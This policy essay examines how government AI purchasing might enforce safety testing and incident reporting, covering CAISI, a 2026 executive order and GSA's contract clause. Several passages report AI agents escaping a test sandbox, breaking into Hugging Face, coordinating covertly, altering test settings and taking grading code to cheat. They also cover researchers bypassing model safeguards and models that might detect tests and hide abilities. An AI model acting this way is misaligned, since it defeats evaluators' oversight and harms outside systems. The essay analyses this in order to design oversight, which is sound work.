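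Simcoe and Toffel had data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with green purchasing rules were larger, richer and better educated than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers therefore matched cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of how much residents cared about green products. This left 26 cities with a rule and 180 without, weighted to make the two groups similar. The groups were also similar in income, education and votes on environmental ballot measures, which the researchers had not used for the matching. They excluded seven cities that also imposed green rules on private buildings, and the four largest cities, which had no good match.

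The main outcome was the number of private buildings that developers registered for LEED certification. Each year that a city had its rule was associated with 2.1 more private registrations than in the matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30 percent increase, but that understates the gain, because they divide one year's gain by 7.4, the average city's total for all eight years. Cities with a rule also registered 0.56 more government buildings a year, so there were nearly four extra private registrations for each extra public one.

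A city that favours green buildings might also give them faster permits, which could explain the result without any effect from purchasing. Simcoe and Toffel tested this in 80 neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own. Private developers there registered 0.15 more buildings a year than in 291 matched cities, or 12 percent more, calculated the same way. The neighbours' permit offices had no new policy to promote, so this is fairly good evidence that the effect came through the building market.

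The researchers also compared the same cities before and after they adopted a rule. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant for the 26 cities, and small but significant for their neighbours. Based on this study, the rules probably had a real effect, but its size in the adopting cities is uncertain.

According to the study, developers didn't want to plan green buildings until local architects and contractors understood the standard, and those professionals had little reason to learn it until there was demand. A city's rule could end the wait by guaranteeing some demand. The results fit this explanation. Cities with a rule gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than the cities they were matched with, although this estimate is only marginally significant. The effect on private building was no stronger in greener cities, which is evidence against the idea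 that the rules worked by making people aware of LEED. It was also no weaker in large cities, where suppliers already competed and prices had less room to fall, which is evidence against the idea that the rules worked by lowering prices.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the result to markets where the government buys a small share, where the standard is already mature or where buyers gain little directly from it. In California, LEED was just becoming the leading standard, governments were large customers for construction, and owners could charge higher rents for certified buildings. Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations and did not measure whether the buildings used less energy.

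### What made a requirement stick

California's cities could rely on a standard that listed features an outsider could check. An airbag is similarly easy to test by checking whether it inflates properly in a crash. A company's security is harder to judge because its staff, software and attackers keep changing, and a certificate may be out of date within months. AI models are probably more like company security than airbags, because developers update them often.

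Even a clear standard needs people who understand it, and they have to invest in training before the work arrives. The exam for LEED professionals cost about $350 in 2004, and one preparation site suggested a course and about 20 hours of extra study. Training a firm to assess defence contractors takes far more, and the firms that had trained lost much of their expected work when the Pentagon suspended the second phase. Assessors will presumably be more cautious next time, so a government that suspends a requirement may face a worse shortage of assessors when it tries again.

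Simcoe and Toffel also note that when a rule draws a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable products, suppliers may settle just above it, including some who would otherwise have done better. They see this as a particular danger when firms wrote the standard themselves to prevent stricter regulation. An evaluation factor that keeps rewarding better results above the minimum would reduce the problem, though it is harder for officials to score.

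Small buyers don't purchase enough to have much influence over vendors. Emily Royall, who led technology evaluation for the city of San Antonio, ran nearly 30 pilot projects and then wrote requirements for responsible AI into the city's larger purchases, but her team soon realised that it lacked the market leverage to make them work. She adds that AI does not yet have the independent laboratories and certificates that cities rely on for products such as water-treatment chemicals.

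Royall wants cities to buy together through a single competitively awarded contract with shared performance standards. A vendor could then reach many customers by meeting one set of requirements, which would spread the cost of meeting them over more sales. Governments already buy staplers and cloud services this way. In September 2025, the procurement committee of the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, was still drafting contract templates and looking for AI purchases that its members could make together.

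## Safety evaluation as a condition of sale

Cities like San Antonio have no independent laboratory to send an AI model to for testing. The US government has its own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST, which had evaluated AI models more than 40 times by May 2026. In June President Trump ordered a second testing process, centred on the National Security Agency (NSA). Both are voluntary for developers, at least on paper. The government could go further and refuse to buy untested models, but it would first have to settle several questions that a voluntary scheme can leave open.

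### What a tested purchase would involve

If the benefits agency that wants AI to summarise claims makes a government safety test an eligibility condition, it has to decide which models need the test. It could decide by a model's abilities, but then every model would need a brief test to show which ones need a thorough one. It could decide by the size of the developer, which is easy to look up. Or it could decide by the job, since a system that only summarises claims can do less harm than one that also sends out payments. The agency knows the job best, but a test of dangerous abilities assesses the model itself, which hackers may be using elsewhere.

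The agency then needs someone to test the model. Its own staff usually can't because, as Tillipman points out, they lack the expertise, the test environments and access to classified threat information. The developer could test its own model and sign an attestation, or a government laboratory or accredited outside firm could do the testing. In May 2026 the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

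The tester needs more access than an ordinary customer has. If the public version of a model doesn't produce malicious code when asked, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the request. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The benefits agency also needs a test of the version it will run, safeguards included, because a model can do badly on one of these tests and well on the other.

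Deciding what counts as passing is harder. A model that completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks may be alarming, but an agency that defends federal networks may want to buy it for that very ability, and a rule that excluded every capable model would leave the government with the weakest ones. The agency could require only that the developer has completed the test, which is easy to check and gives the government some warning of new capabilities. Or it could require that the safeguards withstand a set amount of attack, which serves the agency better but means someone has to decide the amount.

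Finally, the agency needs a rule for updates. If every update needed a new test with a 30-day wait, a developer that changed its model every 60 days would have a version waiting half the time. Without any retesting, the certificate would soon cover a product the agency no longer uses. The contract would need to make the supplier announce changes and specify which ones, such as a newly trained model, require another test.

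### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, in classified environments if necessary. Some of the models they had tested were still unreleased in May.

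CAISI thus has the access that a purchasing condition would need, but it has not published a pass mark. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information and drive "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement does not list the evaluations or specify what a developer must do after a worrying result.

Another agreement, a memorandum CAISI signed with GSA in March 2026, connects it to federal buying. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI helps GSA evaluate performance, security and functionality in agencies' everyday work. The two offices also plan guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it and tools for measuring it afterwards. This is useful to the benefits agency, which wants to know whether a model reads claims correctly. But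 NIST's account includes no minimum that a model must reach to stay on the platform.

CAISI's findings have since become harder for buyers to use. Soon after the June order, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The testing has continued. A federal agency might still get the results through official channels, but a city or a hospital can't use unpublished results to score bids.

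### The June order and the summer of 2026

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Trump signed it on 2 June, without a signing ceremony, after a dispute that also shortened the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

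The order also told officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public release may come much later. A separate clause rules out reading these provisions as creating a mandatory licence for releasing models.

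This is limited as a safety test for purchasing because it covers only cyber abilities and its designation is closer to a warning than a certificate of safety. An agency can't sensibly require a model to be "covered", since that would favour the more dangerous product. But it could require that the developer submitted the model for assessment, whatever the outcome.

Within two weeks the government used a stronger tool than purchasing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the government acted because Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards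 and used the model to write code that exploits software flaws, although Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

The department withdrew the controls almost 20 days later. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, and CAISI had examined the filter and judged it "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to future models, share what it learned about attacks on its safeguards and set aside computing power for joint research.

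This is the closest thing so far to a pass mark, and the government got it by putting all of Anthropic's revenue from the two models at risk. A purchasing condition threatens only federal sales, so it would probably have achieved less. The episode also did not produce a standard that other developers could follow. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls and gave no criteria for doing so.

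OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. On 26 June it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute critical of Trump, argues that Anthropic's treatment influenced OpenAI's decision to comply. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already said in early June that it would take part in the voluntary process. Hale (2026) reported that month, in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, that officials had also pressed Meta to join.

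### The unpublished framework

The framework was due by 1 August. A White House official said it was complete by then but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day staff went over it with the companies involved, and sources told Axios that nobody else would see it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies.

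In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the White House AI framework to be published (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had just sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Democrats in Washington were still pressing for answers in October (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

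On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to supply a list of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Spencer Fane's lawyers had counted the August deadline as missed because nobody could publicly confirm that a framework existed, but the 31 July date suggests that the White House met it.

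Another 28 records are messages to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government argued that releasing the records could gravely damage national security and would reveal confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by 6 November.

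Secrecy makes the framework hard to use in purchasing. A vendor outside the process can't prepare for a requirement it hasn't read, and the official writing the tender may not have read it either. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

### How buying could make the tests compulsory

Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, argues that the order's promise not to create a licence may make little difference even if it is sincere. The leading developers already sell to the government and want to sell more, so the government can turn a voluntary test into a requirement by asking for it when it buys. She describes three ways it could do this.

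Congress could write the requirement into a purchasing statute, as it did for accessible technology. No such law exists for AI testing, and Tillipman doubts there will be one.

The executive branch could also require safety evaluations through formal purchasing policy. It has already set conditions on AI suppliers this way, starting with Trump's order against "woke AI". The White House budget office followed the order with guidance on unbiased AI, and the Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to add a clause to their contracts. The department treats compliance as material to winning an award and getting paid, can terminate the contract of a supplier that doesn't comply, and requires suppliers to pass the clause down to subcontractors at every tier. The same contract terms would work just as well for a safety testing requirement, though they weren't designed for one.

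The third route needs no general rule. A single agency can make participation in the government's tests an evaluation factor, or a contracting officer can weigh it when judging whether a company is fit to do the work. A main contractor also has reason to demand it from the developer whose model it rents, because the contractor could be sued under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes its own certification untrue. A developer may therefore have to meet the government's terms without signing a government contract.

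Tillipman expects agencies to do this largely out of caution. No official wants to have chosen the model behind the next big cyber incident, and a test by someone more expert would help them defend their choice. Developers could cite the test as a credential even if it found that the model was dangerous. Tillipman seems right about officials' incentives, and this could happen without anyone deciding that testing should be compulsory.

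Her prediction that voluntary frameworks tend to become mandatory is less well supported. She relies on FedRAMP and CMMC, but the Pentagon suspended part of CMMC weeks after her article appeared in June. She also writes that such frameworks outlast the administrations that create them, but the secure software attestation did not. A statute protects FedRAMP but not the June order.

Tillipman objects to the terms that would harden into requirements. The threshold for a covered model is classified, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A vendor that loses a contract over the designation could challenge the published terms of the tender, but might never see the benchmark behind the decision. Since she wrote, officials have withheld the framework as well, although the order classifies only the benchmarking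 process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related argument that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith alone.

Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish its testing method but keep the questions secret, since developers would quickly learn to beat published ones. CAISI would accredit outside firms to run the tests in secure facilities, and the NSA would supply details of threats in a confidential annex. Vendors would then know what the tests cover and what standard they had to meet. CAISI would need more money and a legal mandate for this, and only Congress can give it the mandate.

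### Contracts that depend on a greenlight

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had asked for a much blunter version three weeks before the order. In the group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), ARI president Brad Carson urged Trump to award federal contracts only to developers that had completed a government evaluation before release and received "a greenlight for release". Under his proposal, NIST and CAISI would develop the methods, benchmarks and format for disclosing results.

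The rule would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million in the past year on computing to train frontier models, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Carson prefers a threshold based on the developer's size because an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power behind it, so one based on the model alone would soon be out of date. The tests would cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as hacking, and might later extend to abilities such as deceiving overseers and self-replicating.

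Requiring a greenlight is far more demanding than requiring a developer to take part in a test, and Carson doesn't say what result would be enough. The requirement's force depends on how much a developer wants federal business. Suppose a developer expects $300 million from federal contracts, and a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a day. Waiting 30 days for the greenlight would cost it $600 million, so it would make more money by releasing the model immediately and giving up the contracts. The delay may cost little or nothing under the voluntary framework, because the 30 days can run while the developer is still preparing its release.

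Carson seems to have seen the weakness, because the letter also asks Trump to require reports on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, which would bind developers whether or not they sell to the government. It also asks him to work with Congress on an enforcement office that could impose fines. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint, centres on binding standards set by a regulator that could raise but never lower them. The contract condition looks like a stopgap that a president could impose at once.

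### Objections to the gate

Developers will prepare their models for any test they can predict, so a good score may not show how the models perform outside it. Keeping the questions secret helps, but the models themselves may cheat. According to Spencer Fane, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to do this. If a score decides whether a developer can sell to the government, the tester must control the test environment and keep the answers out of the model's reach. CAISI's option of testing in classified facilities should make this easier, though OpenAI presumably thought its own environment was secure too.

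Testers may also fall under the influence of the companies they test. Officials designed the June framework with the developers, and only the participants know the result. Carson accepts that the companies' experts understand the technology best, but wants independent research organisations and academics involved, a public catalogue of methods and findings, and audits by GAO. Tillipman's plan to let several accredited firms do the testing would also avoid relying on a single office that companies could influence. But if developers choose and pay their testers, a firm that fails too many models may lose customers.

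Capture by politicians is a more immediate worry. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which has been in litigation with Anthropic for much of 2026, and the NSA's director decides whether Anthropic's models are covered. Carson proposed that reviewers from a government body step aside while that body is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Applied to the June order, his rule would apparently bar the NSA from reviewing Anthropic's models. That would avoid the conflict of interest, but the government would lose its best hackers as testers.

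Small vendors may be unable to afford testing, as many small defence contractors found with CMMC. Carson's thresholds are meant to exempt them, and a small company that builds its product on a large developer's model could rely on the developer's result, so that one test supports many sales. But the thresholds would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. An agency could close part of that gap by basing the requirement on how a model will be used, and asking for a test of any model that would handle payments or control a network, whoever made it.

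Even a test run honestly will miss some problems. The June process measures only cyber abilities, and AI Now finds that the leaked parts of the framework omit many of the main concerns about AI safety. Rare failures are also hard to catch. A model that makes a serious error once in 10,000 claims has about a 90 percent chance of making none in a trial of 1,000. If the benefits agency then uses it on 10,000 claims a day, it will make about one such error daily. Larger tests help, but they can't cover every situation that will arise in use.

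Carson answers that gates before release are "necessary but insufficient". He gives the example of Mythos, which unauthorised users got hold of in April. A test of the model's abilities could have shown how much harm those users might do with it, but not that Anthropic would fail to keep them out. He therefore wants developers to report incidents whether or not they have released the model involved.

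A safety test before purchase is hardest to rely on when the model can detect the test and behave better, or hide an ability, until it is over. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted, and researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Testers can make their scenarios more like ordinary work, and the version without safeguards may reveal abilities that the public version conceals, unless it also underperforms during testing. A more dependable check is for the agency to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour on real claims. CAISI's agreements already allow testing after release, but an agency that buys through an integrator may see only the finished summaries, while the developer may hold the records of what the model did.

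## Disclosure and incident reporting as contract terms

If an integrator shows the benefits agency only finished summaries, the agency has to rely on its contract to learn what the model did to produce them. Since 19 October 2026, GSA has had a standard clause, 552.239-7001 in its supplement to the FAR, that gives agencies some of this information. GSA wrote it mainly to protect government data. Suppliers must report violations of the clause and changes that weaken a model's safeguards, and the government can test the system and stop using it. But the clause probably would not have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

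### What suppliers must report

GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases of large language models (LLMs), chatbots, AI agents and other products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not cover a builder that uses a chatbot to plan its work on a federal courthouse, because the government neither buys nor uses the chatbot. Where the clause applies, it overrides the supplier's terms of service.

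GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its published regulations. It will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that GSA meant it for the contracts that agencies across the government buy through, so it could reach a large share of federal AI purchases without any new law. But GSA could cancel it about as easily as the White House cancelled the secure software form.

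A supplier has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias in the model's output, weakens its guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes its answers worse or less truthful. It must describe the change, the reason for it, how it evaluated the effects, and any harm it found.

The seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, so the agency gets no advance warning. If a supplier updates the claims system on 1 March and discovers on 20 April that the update made the system less accurate, the supplier has until 27 April to tell the agency, which by then has used the less accurate model for 57 days. A supplier that rarely tests its updates will also find fewer changes to report.

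Agencies get more warning when a model is being retired. The supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the replacement alongside the old model for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is minor. An integrator that doesn't control the model has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must make best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available. Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. An integrator that used all five days would have left its customer 54 days, enough for the full trial if the replacement was ready.

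### What the agency can check for itself

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, checking for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she supports testing for bias but doesn't know what counts as ideological content. A supplier can't know either, and an official could use the phrase against a model whose answers he dislikes.

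The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. On paper, this is the strongest power in the clause because the government doesn't have to prove a violation first, but switching costs may deter an agency from exercising it.

On request, a supplier must provide documents and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles", although GSA has removed the list of those principles from the clause. A requirement for AI agents is more useful to the benefits agency. The supplier must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, the sources it retrieved, the models it passed work to and any access by human reviewers. An agency can therefore learn more than the finished summaries show. However, the requirement covers only what the system records, and GSA concedes in the text that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

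### Subcontractors and open models

The supplier must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM, but only if they handle government data. If the integrator sends the agency's claims to the developer's servers, the developer handles that data and should be covered by the clause. If a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never sees the claims, the developer doesn't seem to be a subcontractor under the clause. This limit makes sense for data protection but less sense for safety, since the developer is the company most likely to discover a dangerous flaw.

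Open models raise the same problem, because a contractor can run an open-weight model on its own computers. The publisher then never handles government data and has no duty to report anything. If it later finds a hidden flaw, the agency will learn about it only when the public does.

GSA distinguishes between kinds of open model in its rules on foreign control. Suppliers need not pass these rules down for a "fully open" model, whose code and training data are public along with its parameters, or for other open-source components. The exception does not cover models for which only the parameters are public. It is unclear how a contractor would apply the rules to a publisher with which it has no contract.

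### How the drafts changed

GSA released a first draft on 6 March 2026 and a second on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August, according to GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except common products such as word processors | Purchases of LLM products that handle government data, including document and productivity tools |
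| Other companies involved | Supplier answers for any company providing the AI | Duties pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening by risk | Foreign-control rules, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Suspending use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
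| Supplier's share of the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had the strictest incident-reporting terms. It required a supplier or the company behind its AI to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours, both to the contracting officer and on a form run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The reporting company then had to send daily updates until it had resolved the problem, and keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days. The June draft kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to the legal publisher PubK.

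GSA made several other concessions in June. It dropped a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", capped the cost of removing a system and promised suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a problem before it terminated a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the duties still applied to companies that had no contract with the government, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker warned its clients that "narrower" did not mean "toothless".

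*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) summarises the more than 75 comments that followed. Palantir, which sells data platforms to the government, objected that it would be responsible for models it didn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, the chipmaker, argued that publishers of open models could not comply with duties about data they never received, so the rule would shut their models out of government. PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, also called those duties unworkable. BSA, a software trade group, took nearly the opposite position to Nvidia and wanted to limit the clause to companies that develop LLMs.

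GSA mostly followed Nvidia, whose chief external affairs officer had written that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". It also cut most of the language on "unbiased AI", which companies, EFF and other civil society groups had opposed. Suppliers now have to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, where BSA had asked for "commercially reasonable efforts". Jessica Tillipman, whose argument about voluntary tests is in the previous section, welcomed the removal of the "unbiased AI principles". GSA's definition of data that could reveal how the government works is also much like hers.

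The companies did not get everything they asked for. PSC had asked for a phased start, but the clause took effect about three weeks after GSA issued it. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, had wanted GSA to describe its benchmarks for "unbiased AI" when it signed a contract, but in the March draft GSA had claimed the right not to disclose its tests. GSA also brought document and productivity tools back into the clause and removed the condition on suspending a model.

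The terms most useful for safety (the seven-day notice, the trial periods for new models and the right to test) were already in the March draft in nearly the same words. Perhaps the companies didn't mind them much, since a large developer already tracks and tests its model versions. Their strongest objections were to being held responsible for problems they couldn't control and to losing rights over data and software.

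Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA if its terms were too far from commercial practice. GSA can write a strict clause, but it can't stop another agency from offering easier terms for the same model.

### The White House memos and other buyers

The White House budget office told agencies in its 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, to put certain terms in their contracts, and GSA wrote its clause in response, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The clause includes a ban on using government data to train AI models, which Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) describes as consistent with the memo.

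The budget office's December 2025 memo on "unbiased AI", M-26-04, requires agencies buying an LLM to ask for the developer's rules on acceptable use and for its model, system or data cards, which are the developer's own summaries of how it built and tested the model. Agencies also need a way for users to send feedback on bad answers. That feedback goes from the agency to the supplier, whereas an incident report has to go from the supplier to the agency.

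California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Executive Order N-5-26 in March 2026. It told state officials to recommend new certifications in which AI companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. These certifications would cover more of a company's conduct than GSA's clause does. But the state would need a separate reporting term to learn about failures that happen after a company signs.

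A group of procurement experts supported by the European Commission publishes model clauses that public bodies can add to their AI contracts. One version covers AI systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one covers the rest. The high-risk version follows the Act closely. It requires the supplier to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and correct the system and inform the buyer if it stops meeting the terms. The clauses are voluntary and bind a supplier only when a public body puts them in a contract.

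A buyer could borrow the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A wrongly refused benefit might qualify under the part on fundamental rights, even if nobody stole any data.

Singapore binds its suppliers through individual service agreements. Its communications ministry, MCI, has told parliament that commercial companies may own and manage the models that agencies use for less sensitive data, under contracts with the government. For sensitive data, agencies may adapt open-source models but must run them on government computers. This makes them less dependent on a supplier to protect the data, but it also means no supplier monitors the model for them. China has published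 guidance for its own agencies, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026), translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The guidance describes itself as a work orientation and basic reference, so it is probably not binding on suppliers.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 of the OpenAI agents taking the cybersecurity test had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from each other. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July, changed the test's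 settings and retrieved its private grading code.

In September, OpenAI reached a 27-month agreement with GSA that gives agencies discounted access to ChatGPT models and charges them for what they use (Jamison 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). The clause came into force three months after the break-in, so OpenAI could not have owed a report under it, but a similar break-in could happen at a supplier whose contract includes the clause.

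The 72-hour notice would probably not apply, because it covers only violations of the clause. The supplier's duties under the clause concern government data and the system it provides to the government, and the test agents were presumably working with neither. Attacking another company may well be illegal, but it doesn't violate these terms.

The result would be different if Hugging Face had been storing an agency's data as a subcontractor on another contract. The main contractor might then have to report that intruders had reached the data, and could do so without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI would still owe no report under its own contract.

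The seven-day notice doesn't fit well either, because it applies when a supplier changes its service in a way that weakens the model's safeguards or performance. The break-in showed what the models could already do, and nobody had changed the version agencies were using. If the supplier responded by restricting that version so heavily that it became worse at ordinary work, it might have to report the restriction but still not the break-in.

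The agency would have a better chance of disclosure if the supplier later replaced the agency's model with one that was more likely to escape its limits, because this could count as a change that weakens "behavioral constraints". The supplier would then have to describe the change and any negative effects it had found. But it could reasonably argue that behaviour in a hacking test is weak evidence of how a system that summarises claims will behave, and the agency would have trouble showing otherwise.

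The agency's own tests would probably miss the problem too. They examine the system as government staff use it, and an agent that sorts claims has little occasion to attack a server. Once the break-in was public, the agency could ask questions or suspend the model that day, but it has only a weak right to be told about such incidents.

The March draft came closer to requiring suppliers to report incidents outside government systems. It used the definition of an incident in the federal law on information security, which covers any event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, as well as violations of the law or of security policies. Neither the definition nor the reporting paragraph was limited to government systems. Read literally, the draft would have given a supplier 72 hours to tell CISA if its agents broke into another company. The supplier would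 surely argue that a clause in a contract to supply chatbots covers only incidents involving those chatbots, and it might win.

If an agent that sorts claims inside the benefits agency's own system found a way into files it had no permission to read and sent them to an outside server, the supplier would have failed to protect government data and would have to report the incident within 72 hours. If the same agent misread a common medical form and wrongly rejected 500 claims, 500 people might miss their rent, but no data would be exposed. The supplier would not have to report the error under either notice requirement unless an update had caused it.

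### A reporting term aimed at safety

A term that covered both the break-in and the rejected claims could be fairly short. In plain words, it might read:

> The supplier must report any event in which one of its AI models gets past a limit on what it may do and affects people or systems outside a planned test. It must also report any event in which a model seriously harms someone's health, finances or legal rights, or would have if nobody had stepped in. The supplier has 72 hours to report from when its staff first have good reason to suspect the event, and 30 days to send a full account. The company that runs the model sends the report to a technical office of the government, which warns every agency using that model. If the supplier reports on time, the report itself is not a breach of contract, and an agency that suspends the model pays a minimum fee for 30 days. The supplier may not punish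 staff for reporting. If it conceals an event, it repays part of the contract price.

The definition of an incident has to leave out ordinary test results. A developer might run 10,000 simulated attacks a week to see what its model can do. If 5 percent succeed and each counts as an incident, the government gets 500 reports a week and will soon stop reading them. Breaking into a dummy server set up for the test is part of what the testers want to measure. An incident occurs when the model reaches something outside the test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Under this rule, OpenAI would also have had to report the agents that ran commands on its research computers, even if no outsider had been affected.

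The 72 hours start when the supplier suspects an incident, because it could otherwise wait until it was certain. GSA's March draft took the same approach. The supplier won't know much after 72 hours, so the first report can be a few lines. If the developer had 72 hours to tell the integrator and the integrator had another 72 to tell the agency, the news could take six days. Having the company that runs the model report directly to the agency avoids this delay, but it requires a flow-down clause that reaches developers whether or not they handle government data. Nvidia's principle would need an exception here, at least for developers that sell access to their models. The requirement would still be hard to apply to open-weight models, whose publishers may have no commercial tie to anyone in the supply chain.

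A contracting officer is a poor recipient for an incident report. He knows about buying and may be responsible for only one agency's contract, while 40 other agencies use the same model. CISA already takes reports of cyber incidents, and CAISI has experts who test AI models, so either could receive the reports and warn the other agencies. The public should get a summary after the supplier has fixed the problem. The contract would have to require this, because CAISI has stopped publishing its own findings on models.

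Protecting a supplier that reports an incident is important because the government can suspend a model at any time. Agencies pay OpenAI for what they use, so a suspension would immediately cut off its income from them. Suppose a supplier would lose $10 million in profit on a $20 million order if the agency stopped using its model for good. If an honest report led to that half the time, reporting would cost the supplier $5 million on average.

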